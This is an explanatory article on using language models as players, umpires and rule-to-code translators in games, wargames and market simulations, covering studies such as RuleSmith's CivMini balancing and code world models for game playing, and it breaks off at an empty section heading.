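# Language Models as Players in Multi-Agent Simulations: What They Can Stand In For and Where Their Play Fails

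## What it means for a language model to stand in for a player

A multi-agent simulation models a situation in which several actors make decisions, and each decision changes what the others face next. The situation may be a board game, a market, a village or a border crisis. Multi-agent simulations also include serious wargames, in which experts take the roles of governments or commanders in an invented conflict and analysts study what happens. Since about 2023, researchers and game designers have used large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in these roles. A *language model player* receives the rules, a role and the current state of the game as text, and responds with an action.

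### Who else has played

The first players were people, who are expensive to bring together and hard to experiment on. A short wargame takes one to three days, and the officers and officials whose judgement it needs are overbooked and may have to fly in, according to *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at a US national laboratory, point out that players bring different backgrounds and vary from day to day, and that few wargames run often enough to average this out. They say that researchers can run dozens of games over months with people, or hundreds in hours with models.

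*Scripted players*, programs that follow fixed hand-written rules for choosing actions, take almost no computing power to run. The RAND Strategy Assessment System of the 1980s let such programs play in the same games as people. A script does the same thing every time, which is sometimes what an experimenter wants, but it covers only the situations its author foresaw. If the designer changes the game's rules, someone has to revise the script.

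Reinforcement learning produces a third kind of player, a program that plays a very large number of games and shifts towards the actions that led to wins. This method produced superhuman Go players, and a related approach produced Meta's Cicero, which in 2022 played at human level in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and betrayals. Such players have to be trained for each game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) notes that Cicero needed extensive data from human play and purpose-built planning components. Trained players can also be brittle. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which they scored almost perfectly at the cooperative card game Hanabi, while the best language model (GPT-4-turbo, now an old model) reached about half the maximum score. The trained players did much worse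 when paired with partners they had not met before, but the language models did not.

Language models are attractive as players because they need neither a script nor a training run. A designer can test a new rule by editing a sentence in the prompt. Running the games costs a modest amount. In August 2025, Duffy and colleagues paid about $1 for a full game of Diplomacy with small models, and between $15 and $250 to test one model over 20 games.

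### How the idea arose

Social scientists have simulated populations of simple programmed agents since the 1980s, well before language models, to see what patterns come out of many small interactions. Robert Axelrod showed in 1986 that cooperation and norms can arise among self-interested agents. In the 1990s, Luc Steels got agents to settle on a shared vocabulary by having pairs of them name things to each other. These agents followed hand-coded rules, exchanged abstract signals, and had no background knowledge of the world.

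Language models already contained that knowledge, and researchers began to treat them as experimental subjects. They prompted a single model to play the economic games that psychologists and economists use on people, often against a scripted opponent, and recorded its choices. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues introduced *Generative Agents*, a simulated town of 25 characters, each run by a language model with its own persona and a stored record of its experiences. A user gave one character the plan for a Valentine's Day party. Other characters passed on the invitations, and several turned up at the right time. Van Duijn and colleagues trace the development from this town to platforms with thousands of agents and, in one case, up to a million.

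Hogan and Brennen (2024) observe in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* that decades of work on automating wargames had dealt almost entirely with games that offer a fixed set of moves. Games in which players describe what they would do in their own words could not be automated, because no program could turn free text into a sensible reply without training data for the task.

### One turn, step by step

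In an invented game, two merchants, Reed and Slate, each sail one ship between three ports for ten turns, buying grain where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. The richer merchant at the end wins. An ordinary program, the *engine*, holds the true state of the game, decides which actions are legal and applies them. The *rulebook* is the rules in natural language. The *harness* is the code between the engine and the model that builds the prompt, reads the model's answer, checks it and passes it to the engine. Reed is a language model player, and it is Reed's turn.

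1. The engine writes the state as text: turn 4 of 10; your ship is at North Port; you hold 3 coins and no grain; grain costs 2 coins here and sells for 5 at East Port; Slate's ship is at East Port.
2. The harness adds the role (you are Reed, finish richer than Slate), the rulebook, usually a list of the legal actions, and the form the answer must take.
3. The model answers `{"action": "BUY", "amount": 2}`.
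4. The harness parses the answer, that is, it picks the action out of the text. A rambling or truncated reply fails at this point.
5. The engine checks the action. Two sacks cost 4 coins and Reed has 3, so the action is illegal. The harness can send the model the error and let it try again, or it can substitute a *fallback action*, a legal move chosen in advance for such cases, say WAIT.
6. On the second try the model answers with one sack. The engine takes 2 coins, adds the grain and moves on to Slate.

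Real harnesses do more of step 1 than one might expect. For Diplomacy, Duffy and colleagues used a harness that computed the nearest enemy and the shortest paths for every unit, and listed every legal move. It also supplied each player's private diary, since a model has no information from earlier calls unless the harness resends it. If an answer was late, garbled or illegal, the harness retried. If retrying failed, it ordered the unit to hold its position.

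If a harness's fallback is to wait, a confused model looks timid. *RuleSmith* (2026), which tunes the rules of a small strategy game by having models play it, uses a harness that falls back first on an attack if one is available. In both cases, the harness chooses some of the recorded moves. Van Duijn and colleagues write this relationship as agent = language model + harness, and a result about a language model player is always a result about both.

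A *zero-shot* player has not been trained on the task at hand, though its prompt may still offer help. *RuleSmith*'s players are zero-shot in this sense, and their prompts contain strategy advice and sample answers. Hogan and Brennen use the term for a setup with no sample answers, so two "zero-shot" results may not be comparable. In both setups the model's parameters stay the same, since prompting, even with examples, does not change them, as *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) explains.

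*Self-play* means games in which the same model, or models of the same kind, fill all the roles. A side's *win rate* is the number of games it won divided by the number played. For a true rate *p* and *N* independent games, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). When the true rate is near 50%, the margin is about 10 percentage points at 100 games and 2 points at about 2,400. Playing more games reduces only this random error, not a model's built-in bias. League and Dawson compare that bias to a butcher's thumb on the scale, which keeps the weight wrong even when a hundred weighings make it very precise.

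### Games without an engine

Many simulations have no engine that could check Reed's purchase. The players describe what they do in their own words, and an *adjudicator*, a person or a model, decides what happens next. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 studies of AI in wargames, distinguishes how freely the players may act from how freely the adjudicator may rule. In chess, the rules fix both the legal moves and their results. Diplomacy lets players say anything to each other but resolves their orders by fixed rules. In some nineteenth-century Prussian staff games, players could only move pieces on a board, but an umpire used his own judgment to decide the results. Both the players and the adjudicator are free in a seminar wargame, or in Dungeons & Dragons outside combat.

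Language models also serve as adjudicators, deciding what happens when players act. In Concordia, a simulation framework introduced in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023), a model acts as the "Game Master", a term from tabletop role-playing. Players state what they attempt, and the Game Master writes what happens. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) uses the same arrangement to restage psychology experiments, dividing them into scenes so that free-text actions stay within the procedure. Snow Globe, Hogan and Brennen's system, asks a model to combine the players' plans into one narrative and include unexpected consequences. People can take any role in Snow Globe, and *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025) describes intelligence staff playing with and against its simulated personas.

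Human umpires have long argued about how much freedom they should have. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes the three usual methods. Under rigid adjudication fixed rules determine the result, under free adjudication the umpire decides, and under semi-rigid adjudication the umpire may overrule the result the rules give. The paper also tested how this freedom affects language models as umpires. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each ruled on 378 actions from nine games, and later ruled on the same actions again with the same dice rolls. The models reversed 3 to 6 per cent of their own outcomes under the semi-rigid method and 14 to 16 per cent under the free method.

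In an open-ended game, the outcome depends on the adjudicator's rulings as well as the player's moves, and the adjudicator also decides which moves are legal. Games run by a software engine are much easier to learn from, which is one reason so much of the hard evidence comes from them.

### Six ways to be a good substitute

"Can a language model replace a player?" is really several questions. The merchants' game shows how they differ.

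| Standard | A player meets it when | Reed fails it when |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | the rules allow its actions in the current state | it buys grain it cannot pay for |
| Skill | it does well against competent opponents | it waits in port for ten turns |
| Consistency | its actions fit its own beliefs and plans | it predicts a high price at East Port, plans to sell there, and sails west |
| Calibration | its stated probabilities match how often things turn out true | it is "90% sure" of Slate's next move and right half the time |
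| Resemblance | it acts as people in the same seat would | it never haggles, hoards or holds a grudge, and people do |
| Right totals | many games together give the figures that the intended players would produce | Reed wins 70% of simulated games and 50% of games between people |

Each standard is tested differently. The game engine can check immediately whether a move is legal.测试

Passing one test of whether a language model can stand in for a player is weak evidence that it will pass another. *RuleSmith* used small language models to balance a game's two factions. When three people played against models with 2 and 8 billion parameters, they won 55 of 60 games against the smaller model and 48 of 60 against the larger. The factions still stayed roughly even. One of them, the Empire, won 45% of the games in the first set and 43% in the second, neither of which is statistically distinguishable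 from half with 60 games per set. The models were much weaker players than the people, but the balance estimated from their play held up, as far as a test with three people can show.

Similarly, a model's play can be inconsistent with what it knows. Van Duijn and colleagues recount a test with GPT-4 in a repeated game where two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. When asked, the model correctly predicted that the other player would alternate between the two composers, but it did not act on that pattern when it played.

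A model's move can match what people did for the wrong reason. In Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever the state of the game. France did invade Russia that year, but the model was repeating the historical move rather than responding to the game.

Totals deserve the most suspicion because errors can cancel out in them. Epstein also had a panel of four model judges rule on his 378 actions and compared their rulings with the rulebook's. The panel changed 40 outcomes, but the total number of successful actions changed by only 8.

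## The case for testing rules with checked language model players

A game designer who changes a rule wants to know how the change affects the game, for instance whether one side now wins too often. Researchers who use language model players to test this argue that the engine enforces the rules, so every recorded game is legal even if the players are poor. They also argue that the players stay the same while the rule changes, so a difference in the results comes from the rule. And because the models need no training, they say, testing the next version of the rules only requires running more games.

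Testing rules with artificial players is older than language models. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and Kramnik (2020) examined nine variants of chess, each a small change to the standard rules. For every variant they trained AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns a game from scratch by playing against itself. They then compared how often games in each variant ended in a win rather than a draw, and how much each piece was worth. Near-optimal play suited their study because they wanted to know what the variants would look like between strong human players. A designer whose customers are beginners needs to know how beginners would play, and would have to train the program again for each rule change.

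Language models play worse than AlphaZero, but on this view they don't have to play well to be useful testers. In *LLMs May Not Be Human-Level Players, But They Can Be Testers*, Xiao and Yang (2024) had models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation play the word puzzle Wordle and the card game Slay the Spire. The models did worse than the average person but tended to struggle where people struggle, which is enough for a designer who wants to know which of two levels is harder.

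### The same players under different rules

The clearest evidence that rules alone can change the results comes from a small market in *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026). It had four model buyers and four model sellers, each able to trade one unit per period. The buyers valued a unit at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and the sellers' costs were 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible result is three trades, in which value exceeds cost by 70, 45 and 5, for a total gain of 120. A fourth trade would lose 35. Efficiency is the share of the 120 that the traders obtain.

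Chupilkin kept the values, costs and payoff instructions fixed and changed only the trading rules. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In bilateral bargaining, the program pairs buyers and sellers at random and each names one price. Averaged over GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, efficiency was 88.6% in the call market and 56.4% in bargaining. When one side posted prices and the other could only accept or reject them, efficiency was about 66%. Buyers got 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted the prices and 14.3% when buyers posted them. The side that posted prices tended to make offers generous enough for the other side to accept.

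Chupilkin stresses that these percentages describe an artificial market, not a human one. They do show that model players react strongly to a rule change, which they must do to be of any use in testing one.

### CivMini

*RuleSmith* goes further by having a program search for better rules. Its test game, CivMini, is a simple game similar to the *Civilization* computer games, played on a 7×7 grid by two deliberately different factions.

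The Empire starts with a city, a Farmer and a Soldier, and the Nomads start with a city and two Cavalry. Of these units, only the Farmer can gather resources, and it is the only one that cannot fight. Cavalry can move two squares a turn, while Empire units move one. A city can use its turn to make resources or spend them on a new unit. Apart from what their city makes, the Nomads earn resources only by killing enemy units, so they have to attack.

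Destroying the enemy city wins the game at once. If both cities are still standing after 16 turns, points decide. Each faction scores for the resources it holds, the battles it has won and the units it has left. Twelve numbers in these rules are adjustable:

| Rule | First version, set by hand | Default in the released code | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting resources | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Resources a Farmer gathers | 2 | 2 | 1 |
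| Resources Nomads gain per kill | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Damage per Empire attack | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Damage per Nomad attack | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Soldier hit points | 13 | 8 | 9 |
| Cavalry hit points | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Cost of an Empire unit | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Cost of a Nomad unit | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Points per resource held | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Points per battle won | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Points per surviving unit | 4 | 1 | 5 |
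| **Empire wins, same model on both sides** | **100% of 100 games** | **11.3% of 300 games** | **47.6% of 500 games** |

The combat numbers suggest roughly why the two untuned versions were so lopsided. Under the default rules, Cavalry kill a Soldier in four attacks (8 hit points, 2 per attack), while a Soldier needs six to kill a Cavalry unit. A city has the same hit points as its side's fighters, so it falls after the same number of attacks. In the first version Soldiers had the advantage, needing three attacks while Cavalry needed 13. In the tuned version both sides need three. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because nearly all the numbers changed together.

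### From the model's answer to a move

The main players are two versions of InternVL3.5, a 2025 model whose weights anyone can download, with 2 and 8 billion parameters (2B and 8B for short). Both are small by current standards. On each turn the harness sends the model the state of the game and the legal actions for each of its units. The model answers once for all of them, in JSON, a standard text format for structured data:

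`{"empire_farmer_0": {"action_type": "GATHER"}, "empire_soldier_0": {"action_type": "MOVE", "to": {"x": 2, "y": 3}}}`

The harness checks whether each action is legal. If an action is missing, unreadable or illegal, the harness replaces it with the first action the unit can legally perform in a fixed order: battle, gather, move, pass. It does not ask the model again. Even if the model produced only nonsense, soldiers would still attack whatever was next to them and farmers would still gather.

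The engine then checks the orders again as it carries them out, because two orders that were both legal at the start of the turn can conflict. If two Soldiers try to move to the same empty square, the first one gets it and the engine changes the other's move to a pass.

This second check changed 3.3% of the 8B model's unit actions (1,126 of 33,834, over 500 games) and 4.6% of the 2B model's. These low figures are not illegal-action rates, because they exclude illegal proposals that the harness had already replaced with legal attacks. *RuleSmith* warns that they do not measure how often answers were unreadable or relied on invented rules, which matters when comparing them with rates from harnesses that check in other ways.

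### Putting a number on balance

To compare rule sets, a search program needs a single number for how unfair each one is. *RuleSmith* uses a *balance loss*:

L = |w_E − 0.5| + |w_N − 0.5| + 0.5 · w_D

Here w_E and w_N are the shares of games that the Empire and the Nomads win, and w_D is the share of draws. Under the default rules, 300 games between 8B models gave 34 Empire wins, 264 Nomad wins and 2 draws, so:

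L = |0.113 − 0.5| + |0.880 − 0.5| + 0.5 × 0.007 ≈ 0.387 + 0.380 + 0.003 = 0.77

The loss is 0 when the sides split the games evenly with no draws, and 1 when one side wins every game. Draws add more to the loss than the factor of 0.5 alone, because each draw also lowers both win rates. If a fifth of the games are draws and each side wins half the rest, the loss is 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3.

The formula measures only fairness, so a coin toss has a loss of 0. The paper does report some variety of play. There were 229 different three-turn openings in 300 games under one tuned rule set, and both factions won by more than one route. The paper does not establish whether tuning made the game more varied or more enjoyable.

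Small samples also raise the loss. Fair rules rarely produce exactly 8 wins each in 16 games, and because the formula takes absolute values, a deviation in either direction adds to the loss. The average loss of a perfectly fair rule set without draws is about 0.2 over 16 games and about 0.1 over 64.

The search uses Bayesian optimization, a method for finding good settings when each trial takes a lot of computation. It starts with ten random rule sets. It fits a statistical model to their losses to predict the loss of untried rule sets and how uncertain each prediction is, then picks the candidate with the largest expected improvement on the lowest loss so far. The program rounds the candidate's numbers to permitted values and plays 16 to 64 games with it, using more games for promising candidates. After 100 rounds and about 3,500 games, it keeps the candidate with the lowest loss. With 8B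 models on both sides, this takes about 40 hours on eight data-centre graphics processors. Two other search methods found comparably balanced rules, so the argument does not depend on Bayesian optimization.

### What the tuned rules did

A search that keeps the rules with the lowest loss may select rules that scored well by luck, so new games give a better test. Under the tuned rules, the Empire won 47.6% of 500 new games, with a 95% interval from 43.3% to 52.0%. Three more searches from different starting points ended at win rates of 51.7%, 49.3% and 52.7%, over 300 games each. The improvement over 11.3% is clear. The 500 games don't quite establish that the true rate is within five points of 50%, because the interval extends below 45%, as the paper acknowledges.

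Another search, which used a different formula for choosing candidates, shows why the fresh games were needed. It found a rule set with a loss of zero, but the Empire won 57.7% of 300 new games played under those rules. A rule set that gives the Empire a 58% chance of winning will still split 16 games evenly about one time in six, so a search through 100 candidates is likely to find some that look balanced by chance.

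The balance also carried over to other models. Under the rules tuned with InternVL, the Empire won 50 of 100 games when Qwen3.5-9B played both sides, 51 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 47 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model and the strongest tested. Runs of 100 games can rule out a large imbalance but not a moderate one. Searches for balanced rules on maps from 5×5 to 11×11 squares also ended with win rates near 50%. A version with a third faction, whose priests convert enemy units, was nearly balanced too, with win rates of 32%, 33% and 35%.

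The language model players won every game against an opponent that picked legal actions at random. They won between 54% and 78% of games against a simple greedy script that gathered if it could, attacked anything adjacent, and otherwise advanced. The win rate depended on the model's size, its side and the rules. The three human players won 55 of 60 games against the 2B model and 48 of 60 against the 8B model. They lost mostly in their first games, before they had paid attention to how the scoring worked.

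In a separate study, four people played each other under the same tuned rules. Each player took both sides against every other player, and the Empire won 32 games to the Nomads' 28.

All of these people co-wrote the paper. The four in the second study were graduate students with experience of strategy games. In the games against models, they did not know which model they faced, which helps limit bias, but they knew what the project was trying to show. They also don't represent the people who might buy a game.

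The games between people and models are weaker evidence about balance than they seem. The Empire won close to half of them, but each person played each side equally often. If people had won every game, the Empire would have won exactly half, even under rules that were far from fair between equal players. Against the 8B model, people won 22 of 30 games as the Empire and 26 of 30 as the Nomads, so the Empire won 22 + 4 = 26 of the 60 games.

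Comparing people's results with each side is a better check, and they did slightly better as the Nomads. They won 29 of 30 games as the Nomads against the small model and 26 of 30 against the larger one, compared with 26 and 22 as the Empire. With so few games, this difference may be chance. The 32–28 result between people is better evidence of balance because the opponents were closer in skill, though the 95% interval for the leading side's win rate is wide, from 41% to 65%.

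### How much of the play is the model's

*RuleSmith* describes its players as models that read a rulebook and play from it. The prompts in its appendix show that the models get only part of the rulebook, along with a good deal of other help.

The harness selects three of the rulebook's ten entries with a fixed search query, so every prompt contains the same three, which cover turn structure, what cities can do, and general strategic advice. The prompts never include the entries on combat, movement and scoring. Two of the omitted entries contradict the engine. One gives a typical game length of 10 turns when the limit is 16, and the other allows Cavalry to gather resources, which the engine forbids. But the included entry on cities repeats the error about Cavalry, and according to the strategic advice, Nomads gain resources only by killing. The list of legal actions prevents this conflicting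 information from doing much harm.

The prompt also contains a strategy guide generated by ordinary code, which uses the units' positions to compute a suggested action for each. The guide lists these actions as finished JSON under the heading "COPY THESE EXACT ACTIONS", followed by a reminder to copy them. On the Empire's first turn under the tuned rules, it suggests that the city build a Soldier, the Farmer gather and the existing Soldier advance. A model can produce a complete turn by copying these lines, without understanding any of the rules.

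The natural control for measuring how much of the play comes from the model is a player that carries out the guide's suggestions without one. *RuleSmith* has no such baseline. It compares its models with random play and with a separately written script, but following the guide's suggestions might be enough to win every game against random play.

Some evidence suggests that the models change the guide's play, and perhaps improve it. The guide works from unit positions alone and every game starts from the same position, so pure copying would give the same opening every time. In 300 games, the 8B models produced 11 different first turns. But the models' text is sampled with some randomness, so these departures from the guide may be noise rather than judgement. The 8B model also beats the 2B model heavily, although both receive a guide. It may choose better moves, or it may just copy more accurately.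 Testing the model with the guide, the guide alone, and the model alone would separate these explanations and take few resources.

The missing rules also matter because the exercise is meant to show how play responds when a rule changes, and the players mostly cannot see the change. The rulebook entries name the twelve adjustable numbers but never give their values. The sample prompt shows three of the values: the faction's resources and the hit points of the two kinds of fighter. The two unit costs can show up only indirectly, through whether the city can build. The values of the other seven (damage on each side, gathering, the gain per kill and the three scoring weights) appear nowhere.

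The prompt doesn't show the model players the current scoring values, so when the search raises the points for a surviving unit from 1 to 5, they can't respond by protecting their units. The result changes only because the engine adds up the score differently. The search therefore finds values that balance games between players with fairly fixed habits. One of those habits comes from the system prompt, which tells both factions to put attack first. People adapt to scoring rules, as the participants did after their first few games. Printing the current values in the prompt would be an easy fix. Chupilkin's prompts are better in this respect because they include instructions for the decision that each trading rule requires.

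### Balanced for whom

Even with a perfect prompt, a win rate depends on the two players as well as the rules. *RuleSmith* shows this by tuning the rules four times, once for each combination of the 2B and 8B models, and then playing every tuned version with every combination. The table gives the Empire's wins in 100 games.

| Rules tuned for | 2B on both sides | Empire 2B, Nomads 8B | Empire 8B, Nomads 2B | 8B on both sides |
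|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B on both sides | **48** | 32 | 73 | 55 |
| Empire 2B, Nomads 8B | 81 | **47** | 91 | 75 |
| Empire 8B, Nomads 2B | 37 | 6 | **52** | 29 |
| 8B on both sides | 53 | 24 | 81 | **51** |

Each version of the rules is close to even for the pair of players it was tuned for. The rules tuned for two 8B players also work for two 2B players, and vice versa, so a moderate change in overall skill does not seem to matter if both sides share it. But the rules tuned for two 8B players are not balanced for an unequal pair. The Empire wins 81 games when it has the stronger model and 24 when it has the weaker one. Under the rules tuned to help a weak Nomad player, the Empire wins only 6 games in 100 when the strong model plays the Nomads and the weak one plays the Empire.

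The commercial studio Riot Games sets separate balance limits for players of different skill. In its *dev champion balance framework* (2019) for the online game League of Legends, the upper limit for a character that opponents seldom ban is a 54.5% win rate among average players and 54% among skilled ones. Riot's *dev balance framework update*, for the mobile version of the game, gives the example of a character that wins 56% of games among average players but under half among skilled and elite ones. The company would probably weaken that character, even though it is not too strong among the best players. Balance depends on the group of players, so a designer who tests with models has to say which group the models represent.

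The choice of model can change which rule looks better. In Chupilkin's markets, three of the four models traded far more efficiently in a continuous double auction than in bilateral bargaining. In the auction, traders arrive one at a time and either accept a standing offer or post their own. GPT-5 reached 89.1% efficiency in the auction and 57.1% in bargaining, while Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, with 35.2% in the auction and 81.0% in bargaining. A designer who tested only with Gemini would have chosen bargaining, even though the other three models traded less efficiently under it.

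### Whether shared biases cancel

*RuleSmith* argues that because the same model plays both factions, a peculiar habit such as a general preference for attack affects both and largely cancels out in the difference between their win rates. The paper acknowledges that balance is still relative to the players who produced it.

A shared habit can help one side more than the other in CivMini, because its factions differ on purpose. It could not do so in a symmetrical game, where both sides have the same pieces and options. Suppose that attacking too eagerly lowers the Empire's win rate by 8 percentage points, because its Soldiers leave the Farmers unguarded, but lowers the Nomads' by only 2, because they have to attack anyway. The search would remove the resulting 6-point gap by making the Empire stronger, and the Empire would then win too often among people who guard their Farmers.

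The transfer results are the evidence on whether anything like this happened in CivMini, and they mostly support the reply. The rules stayed near even with Qwen, with both Gemini models and in games between people. The model results are weaker evidence because, as far as the paper describes the setup, the models played from the same kind of prompt, including the strategy guide, and so shared the most obvious source of bias. The people had the rulebook but no guide, so their 60 games are more valuable than such a small sample would usually be.

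Auctions allow a stricter test, because economists have decades of results with human bidders. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared five models with people in seven auction settings. For each setting, they measured the average distance between the bids and those theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. In a first-price auction, the winner pays their own bid, so bidders have to work out how far below the item's value to bid. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to the bidder. People miss the recommended bid by about 25% in first-price auctions and 6% in second-price auctions, according to figures the researchers reconstructed from published experiments.

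The models' errors differed from people's in size and often in direction. People tend to bid too much in second-price auctions, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash tended to bid too little. Yet for these two models and Claude 3.5 Haiku, as for people, first-price auctions were harder than second-price ones, and rising-price auctions were easier than sealed-bid ones where there was enough data to tell. Across five formats, the rank correlation between difficulty for GPT-4o and difficulty for people was 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order. In a simulated online marketplace, 63% of the decisive bids came in the last period when the closing time was fixed, and only 7% when late bids extended the auction. Data from eBay and early Amazon show the same ordering. Although the models' biases did not cancel out, they were regular enough across formats that the comparison between rules still held.

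The other two models failed as stand-ins for people. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, bid almost exactly according to theory, so it made hardly any errors to compare with people's. Llama-3-8B made large errors and ranked the formats in the reverse of the human order. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend using panels of models for screening, to predict which of two designs people will find harder or in which direction a change will shift their behavior. They advise against using the panels to estimate the size of an effect.

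By that standard, model players can support the claim that CivMini's default rules favour the Nomads far more than the tuned ones do. But the 48% win rate is a magnitude, and a designer who needs that figure for human players has to measure it with human players. Llama-3-8B is also about as large as the bigger of the two models that tuned CivMini, though more than a year older. Switching to a stronger model may not fix the problem, as GPT-5-mini's near-perfect bidding shows, so designers should first test any model they choose on rules for which human results already exist.

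## The case for having the model write the rules as a program

CivMini already had an engine, so its language models only had to choose moves. A designer with a new game often has only a rulebook. Some researchers think a language model should read that rulebook once, before play starts, and translate it into code that checks or chooses moves.

*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) argues against letting the model play unaided mainly because of illegal moves, which caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in an online chess competition. Yet the same model can write a program that recognises legal chess moves. The program treats the same position the same way every time, and a designer can test it before anyone plays.

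In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) also stopped using the language model to choose moves. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a *code world model*, a program that computes a game's legal actions and next states, and a search algorithm used this program to plan moves. The language model then only has to translate the rules accurately, and the search can find better moves when given more computing time.

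### From rulebook to program

A code world model has functions for everything an engine must work out: whose turn it is, which actions are legal, what state follows an action, what each player can see, and when the game ends and with what score. In the merchants' game, a few lines of Python could produce the list of legal actions (leaving out sales):

```python
def get_legal_actions(state):
    actions = ["WAIT"] + ["SAIL " + port for port in state["other_ports"]]
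    affordable = state["coins"] // state["grain_price"]
    actions += [f"BUY {n}" for n in range(1, affordable + 1)]
    return actions
```

Reed has 3 coins and grain costs 2, so `affordable` is 1 and the list never includes the two-sack purchase that the engine rejected earlier.

Lehrach and colleagues recorded five games played with random legal moves. They gave Gemini the recordings, the rulebook and the names of the functions to write. Their harness used every recorded move to test whether Gemini's program listed the same legal actions, reached the same next state and gave the same score as the recording. When a test failed, the harness sent Gemini the error message and asked for a corrected version. It stopped when every test passed or after 500 calls to Gemini.

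The harness keeps earlier versions of the program and chooses which version to repair next by *Thompson sampling*, a partly random method that favours versions passing many tests but also gives those with few repair attempts a chance. This lets it abandon a series of repairs that isn't improving the program.

A game that exists only as a rulebook has no recorded games to test a program against. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) instead run 100 random games to look for crashes and contradictions, such as an unfinished game with no legal move, and compare the program with about five short scenarios that a stronger model writes from the rulebook. If the stronger model and the model that writes the program misread a rule in the same way, the program will still pass. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing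 Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline that sends compiler errors back to the model up to 100 times, but a compiler can't detect a misunderstood rule in well-formed code.

### Choosing a move by search

*Monte Carlo tree search* chooses a move by simulating many games from the current position. Each simulation first follows moves the search has already examined, favouring those that have gone well but also trying neglected ones. When it reaches a new position, the search adds that position to the tree and estimates its value, usually by playing random moves to the end of the game. It then uses the result to update the average for every move on the path. Lehrach and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations before each move. In Reed's case, simulations that begin by buying grain would tend to end with more coins than those that begin by waiting, so the search would come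 to favour buying.

The search has to start from a complete position, which a player in a card game cannot see. Gemini therefore also writes an inference function that guesses a full history of the game, including the hidden cards, from what the player has seen and done. The harness tests a guess by replaying it in the code world model and checking that the player would have seen exactly the same things.

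A variant called *information-set Monte Carlo tree search* starts each simulation from a new guess about the hidden information and pools the results for positions the player cannot tell apart. A player holding the King in a three-card poker game would simulate some games against a Queen and others against a Jack. The replay test shows that a guess is possible, but not that the function makes likely guesses more often than unlikely ones.

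### Results in games without hidden information

Lehrach and colleagues tested ten two-player games, five with hidden information and five without. Four were new, so that Gemini could not have seen code for them. *Boardwalk* (2025), which asked three models to program 12 board games, dealt with the same problem by disguising the names of the games and their pieces.

The main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. It had the same rulebook and recordings but no list of legal moves, and an illegal move forfeited the game. Another opponent ran the same kind of search on the true rules.

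For the games without hidden information, Gemini needed between 2 and 17 calls on average to write a program. The programs matched the true rules on every test move, except in backgammon, where they matched on 99.93%. The table combines the games in which the search player moved first with those in which it moved second.

| Game | Wins in 200 games against Gemini 2.5 Pro | Wins by Gemini's forfeit | Wins and losses against search with the true rules |
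|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | 200 | 200 | 7.5% and 92.5% |
| Connect Four | 200 | 3 | 48.5% and 51.5% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 5 (195 draws) | 0 | all draws |
| Generalized tic-tac-toe (new) | 182 | 0 | 62.5% and 37.5% |
| Generalized chess (new) | 200 | 189 | 33.5% and 30% |

The backgammon and chess results are evidence that Gemini made illegal moves, not that it planned badly. The Connect Four and generalized tic-tac-toe results are much better evidence for the search, because almost all of the wins in those games came from play on the board.

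Lehrach and colleagues describe their player as about as good as the one with the true rules. That is true of four of the games, but in backgammon their player lost more than 90% of its games. A program can evidently be right about 99.93% of test moves and still be a poor basis for planning.

### Results in games with hidden information

Hidden information made the programs less reliable. In the easier condition, where the recordings revealed the hidden cards afterwards, the programs matched the true rules on 98% to 100% of test moves in four games: a bargaining game, Leduc poker (a very small form of poker), and the new games Quadranto and Hand of War. The program for gin rummy, which has complicated scoring, reached only 75% after all 500 calls.

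In bargaining, the search player averaged 8.9 points a game and Gemini averaged 4.0. The search player won 83% of Quadranto games and lost 13%. In Leduc poker, it was even when it went first and ahead when it went second, though the results varied a lot. In Hand of War, it won 34% of games and lost 59%, and it forfeited 50 of the 118 games it lost.

In gin rummy, the search player beat Gemini by a wide margin because Gemini forfeited at least 99% of the games. The search player itself forfeited 94% of its games against the player with the true rules, and it scored slightly worse than an opponent making random moves.

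In the harder condition, the recordings never revealed the hidden cards. The bargaining program's guesses passed only 67% of the tests, and its lead over Gemini shrank, at 7.1 points to Gemini's 6.5. Results in Hand of War improved to 48% wins and 34% losses, perhaps because Gemini was free to write a simpler program.

The main result is that the method matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games, but forfeits decided three of those nine almost entirely. Giving Gemini a list of legal moves would have been a fairer test of planning.

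### Code that checks the model's answers

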